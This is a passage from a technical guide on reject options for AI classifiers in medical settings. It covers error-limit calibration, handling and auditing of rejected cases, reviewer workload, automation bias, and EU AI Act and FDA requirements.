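When two thirds of the frames were removed, accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points and mean stated confidence by 2.8. Ortiz concludes from the small drop in confidence that it does not track the available evidence. But many questions could still be answered from the remaining six frames, so a small drop was reasonable. The threshold also kept the selective error at about 9%.

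Two other results support Ortiz's concern better. With frames from only the first half of each video, the model's accuracy with single-letter answers fell by 5.1 points, but its mean top token probability fell by only 1 point. The average in the table is stable, but results differ by type of question. On descriptive questions, the error among accepted answers rose from 7.4% to 13.6% with six frames, while coverage stayed at 81%. With 81 accepted answers in each condition, this rise could be due to chance.

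The test also shows that certifying a limit on the error rate can greatly reduce coverage. With all the frames, 18 of the 191 accepted answers were wrong, so the upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence is 13.7%, too high for a 10% limit. At a threshold of 0.92, one of the 52 accepted answers was wrong, which lowers the bound to 8.8%, but coverage is only 17%.

Replacing the evidence is a harsher test than removing some of it. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) replaced the passage containing the answer with one that supported no answer. On a set of conversational questions, a rule based on semantic entropy still accepted most of the altered prompts, partly because no threshold was strict enough to reach the intended coverage. A rule based on disagreement among several fine-tuned versions of a model accepted 3.6% to 7.6% of them. The clinic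 can run this test by swapping in the wrong leaflets. If the system still accepts most answers, the clinic needs a separate check that the leaflet supports the answer.

### A reference set in place of the training data

A user who cannot see the vendor's training data can still measure how far a new question is from past questions for which people have graded the model's answers. The user runs each past question through a small public embedding model and stores the vector with the grade. For a new question, the system finds the nearest stored questions and computes a distance percentile and the share of those questions that the model answered correctly, such as 85% if it was right on 17 of the nearest 20.

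Wang and Zhang describe APRICOT, a trained version of this idea. It groups similar questions, computes the share answered correctly in each group, and trains a second model to predict that share from the question and the answer. Schmaltz's estimator can use the same graded cases, with "right" and "wrong" as its two classes.

These distances do not measure what the vendor's model has learned. A question unlike any in the clinic's records may be easy if the answer is widely available online, while a familiar-looking one may be hard because similar questions can have different answers. For example, stitches on the face and stitches on the back may need to come out at different times. *SHIFT-JEV* left distance out of its error score for a similar reason, after finding that predictions on distant inputs were often wrong under some changes and mostly right under others. It used distance only to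 choose which threshold to apply, which made little difference.

The share of similar questions answered correctly is therefore the more promising signal, and distance is better used to flag cases where those questions are poor matches. A user can combine both signals with the model's stated confidence in a logistic regression, fitted on graded cases outside the reference and calibration sets. After a model update, the stored question vectors remain valid, but the grades have to be replaced because they apply to the old model's answers.

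## Handling rejected cases and keeping the system calibrated

Rejecting a case reduces harm only if whoever handles it next does better than the model would have. Suppose a group of clinics sends 10,000 photographs a day to the system, which accepts 85% of them and gets 2% of those wrong, making 170 errors. The model would have got 25% of the 1,500 rejected photographs wrong.

| What happens to the 1,500 | Wrong answers among them | Wrong answers in all |
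|---|---|---|
| The clinics use the model's answer anyway | 375 | 545 |
| Reviewers get 10% wrong | 150 | 320 |
| Reviewers get 25% wrong | 375 | 545 |
| Nobody looks at them | 0, but 1,500 patients get no answer | 170 |

If reviewers get 25% of the rejected photographs wrong, the clinics pay for 1,500 reviews a day without reducing errors. Photographs the network rejects are often hard for people too, so a dermatologist's accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't reliably predict their accuracy on rejected ones. The clinics should measure reviewers' accuracy on rejected photographs, checking against biopsy results where they exist.

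### Matching the next step to the reason for rejection

If the system rejects a photograph because it is blurred, a second one takes a minute and may be enough to classify the case. If the lesion itself is ambiguous, another photograph probably won't help, but a biopsy will. A case unlike anything in the network's training data should go to a specialist, since a similar model probably wasn't trained on such cases either.

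A stronger model can handle some of the rejected cases, but it needs its own threshold, calibrated on cases that the weaker model rejected, because its accuracy on all photographs would overstate its accuracy on these. If it accepts 900 of the 1,500 rejected cases and gets 5% of them wrong, the two models together get 215 of 9,400 accepted cases wrong, or 2.3%, and people handle the remaining 600.

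A safe default is an action that does little harm whatever the truth is. For example, "see a dermatologist" is a safe default if the appointment is within days, but a poor one if the wait is four months. Sikar and colleagues point out that a reliable classifier does not make the whole system safe, because data collection or a later decision can still fail.

### Seventy-five hours of review a day

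At three minutes each, 1,500 reviews take 75 hours, or about six hours a day for each of 13 people. If coverage drops from 85% to 80%, the reviews take 100 hours, a third more. The drop may come when the data have changed and the cases are least familiar to the reviewers.

Sikar and colleagues accept that strict cut-offs mean more manual classification, but report that only 0.04% of test images fell in the range where correct and wrong predictions overlap. They tested handwritten digits and small photographs of animals and vehicles, with no human reviewers, so this figure does not predict a clinic's workload.

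A team with exactly 75 hours will fall behind even if average coverage never changes, because it can't save spare hours from a quiet day for a busy one. If coverage falls to 82%, the system sends 1,800 cases a day to people who can finish 1,500, and after 20 working days 6,000 patients are waiting.

Lowering the threshold until the system accepts 85% of cases again is an easy way to stop the queue from growing, but it adds errors. The 300 extra cases accepted each day have the lowest scores of all accepted cases. If the model is wrong on 12% of them, it makes 36 more errors a day. This is easy to miss on a monthly chart because the selective error rises only from 2.0% to 2.4%. Operators can easily see that the queue has stopped growing, so they may lower the threshold again the next time it grows.

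An operator who changes the threshold to shorten the review queue is keeping coverage fixed instead of keeping errors under the limit, probably without anyone having decided to. Only the person responsible for the error limit should be able to change a threshold, and only to one that has passed its test on calibration cases. The clinics also need a way to handle long queues without changing the threshold, such as paying for overtime or accepting fewer new patients. Reviewers can also take cases in order of possible harm. A photograph with a 40% chance of melanoma should come before one that might show either a mole or a wart, even if the network is less confident about the second photograph.

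### What clinicians do when the model abstains

There is little direct evidence on how people work with a system that abstains. In one experiment, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 clinicians made treatment decisions for patients who might have pneumonia, heart failure or COPD (a chronic lung disease). The clinicians worked without AI, with all of a model's predictions, or with only those left after the researchers withheld the potentially harmful ones.

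Withholding those predictions reduced the damage from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output too readily, but it also increased false negatives.

The damage from wrong predictions is a reason not to show reviewers the model's guess on a rejected case. Reading each case before seeing any prediction did not fully protect the clinicians in the experiment. The rise in false negatives is harder to explain, but clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a hint that the disease was absent. The clinics should therefore mark a rejected photograph "not assessed" rather than leave the prediction field blank. This may not be enough, so they should also track how many melanomas their reviewers miss.

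The experiment tested abstention under more favorable conditions than real use would offer. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so they withheld every wrong prediction and no correct ones. A real reject option lets some wrong predictions through and withholds many correct ones. The experiment also could not measure harm from overtrust in accepted predictions, because every prediction that clinicians saw under abstention was correct.

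That harm could be large. Suppose clinicians who double-check the accepted cases normally catch half of the 170 daily errors, so that 85 reach patients. If they hear that the system "only answers when it is sure" and then catch only a fifth of the errors, 136 reach patients. The selective error is 2% either way, so no one could detect the difference from the calibration data.

### Why labels from rejected cases mislead

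The 1,500 cases that reviewers label each day are a poor basis for recalibration. They all scored below the threshold, so they can't be used to estimate the error rate above it. Suppose a new camera makes the network confidently wrong on some lesions, and the selective error rises from 2% to 6%. The system now makes 510 errors a day on accepted cases, but the rejected cases may look the same as before.

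Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Beyond the Training Distribution* gives the example of lending, where outcomes are known only for approved borrowers. In medicine, doctors learn many outcomes only for patients who get a follow-up test, and the model's output may influence who gets one. If the system classifies a mole as benign, nobody takes a biopsy, so a mistake can stay hidden for years.

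The standard correction weights each labelled case by the inverse of its chance of getting a label. If $\pi_i$ is that chance, $e_i$ is 1 when the model is wrong on case $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of all cases, the estimated error rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{labelled}} \frac{e_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Weighting works only if every kind of case has some chance of getting a label and that chance depends only on recorded information. If accepted cases never get labels, their chance $\pi_i$ is zero and no weighting can make up for the missing labels.

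A random audit of accepted cases meets both conditions, because the clinics set each case's chance of being audited. Auditing 1% of accepted photographs means checking 85 a day, which takes a little over four hours. Each audited case has a weight of 100 and each rejected case a weight of 1. If the clinics find 2 errors among the 85 audited cases and 375 among the rejected cases, the model's estimated error rate on all cases is (200 + 375)/10,000, or 5.75%. The true rate in the example is 5.45%. One day's estimate is noisy, because each error found in the audit adds one percentage point.

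The clinics estimate the selective error from the audited cases only. After 20 days they might have 34 errors in 1,700 audited cases, which is 2.0%, with an upper bound of about 2.7% at 95% confidence. Rare classes need larger samples, as in calibration. To find missed melanomas, the clinics can audit a larger share of the "benign" predictions with the highest melanoma probabilities, as long as they record that share and reweight the results to correct for the oversampling.

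Auditors should not see the model's answer, because seeing it would bias their labels towards agreement and make the model look better than it is. The clinics can't order biopsies for randomly chosen patients with harmless-looking moles, so the audit label will usually come from two dermatologists working separately or from a second photograph taken some months later.

### A maintenance routine

1. Log every case with its time, site, device, model version, preprocessing version, score, threshold and outcome. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* guide also recommends recording users' changes and any breach of a performance target.
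2. Draw the audit sample by random number each day, and have people label it blind.
3. Check the rejection rate and the distance alarms weekly, and the audited error monthly, by predicted class and by site.
4. Recalibrate after any change of model, prompt, preprocessing, sensor, patient population or diagnostic definition. A software update inside a camera counts.
5. Test the new threshold on fresh cases before it goes live, and record who approved it.

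The monthly check needs a rule, fixed in advance, for when to raise an alarm. If the twelve checks are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a system with no problems has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance below 5%, but real problems then take longer to detect. Most clinics can tolerate a few false alarms because they require only some extra labelling, whereas a missed problem leads to wrong diagnoses.

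If the audit shows that the limit no longer holds, it is safest to stop accepting predictions until a new threshold passes. Reviewing all 10,000 photographs then takes 500 hours a day. Clinics don't keep that many people in reserve, so they have to decide beforehand which patients to see first and which can wait.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

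*Article 15* of the amended EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout the system's life but doesn't give a number. The provider has to declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. The article doesn't mention coverage, so a buyer who reads "99% accurate" should ask whether that figure leaves out rejected cases, and how many there were.

*Article 14* requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias, override or disregard any output, and stop the system in a safe state. Under *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are representative enough for the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system, suspend use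 if it has reason to think there is a risk as defined in the act, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

*Article 12* requires automatic logging of events. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring. *Article 72* also requires providers to collect and analyse performance data over the system's lifetime, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for this by 2 September 2027.

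None of these articles requires a reject option. Article 14 lets a person refuse an output, whereas a reject option makes the system withhold it. Article 15 comes closest, since it allows "backup or fail-safe plans" as one way to make a system robust. A reject option can still help a provider meet these duties.

The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the act focuses on providers and neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. The review queue is part of that context. A dermatologist with 1,800 cases to review and time for 1,500 will be tempted to agree with whatever the screen shows, however well the provider has explained the risk.

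Detailed technical standards could fill some of these gaps, but most do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest as still in development.

### US guidance on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI-enabled medical devices. Its final guidance on updating them, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is directly relevant to recalibration. The law firm Knobbe Martens describes such a plan as a document setting out which modifications the manufacturer will make and how it will assess them. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each one, though some other changes still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues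 Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

A manufacturer could therefore describe in its plan how it will reset a threshold, including the data and test it will use. A clinic that wants to change a threshold built into a device should ask the manufacturer whether the plan covers that change.

A broader FDA draft guidance from January 2025 covers AI-enabled devices from design to maintenance. It advises manufacturers on how to describe their monitoring of performance after sale, according to 24x7's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance for AI-Enabled Devices*. It was still a draft in October 2026, and Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the agency had made finalising it a priority for the coming 12 months. Guidance on devices that use generative AI was at an earlier stage. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that asked for views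 on monitoring, among other topics.

The FDA states that its guidance does not create legally enforceable duties, so neither document alone can require a manufacturer to include a reject option.

### The record an assessor should be able to inspect

Checklists for the AI Act mostly test whether documents exist. For example, *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, has yes-or-no items on whether the accuracy, error rates and limits are documented and whether robustness tests are complete. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, sets a stricter standard for oversight. It does not accept an organisational chart as evidence and calls for the reviewer's name and authority, the trigger for intervening and the escalation route.

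An assessor should also be able to recompute the main numbers. For a reject option, that takes the following records:

| Record | What the assessor can check |
|---|---|
| Error limit, failure probability, the accuracy they apply to, and who approved them | Whether the clinic set the limit before it saw any results |
| Source, dates, labelling rule and split of the calibration set | Whether it matches the current patients and is separate from the training data |
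| Every threshold tried, with accepted cases, errors and upper bound | Whether the bound is right and allows for the search |
| Results on held-out sites or devices | How the threshold performed where conditions were new |
| Case log with inputs, versions and scores | Whether rerunning a case gives the same decision |
| Audit results with sampling chances | The selective error since launch, by class and site |
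| Daily review load, hours available, waiting times and reviewers' errors | Whether rejected patients got a better answer, and how soon |
| Every change of threshold, with its date, reason, test and approver | Whether each new threshold passed a test before use |
| Suspension plan | Who can stop the system, and what then happens to patients |

Six months of logs, the legal minimum in the EU, will often be too short for this, because a missed melanoma may take longer to come to light. The assessor should also compare the dates of the threshold changes with the waiting times. If the threshold dropped each time the queue grew, the clinics were using it to manage their workload, and the assessor should ask to see the tests.
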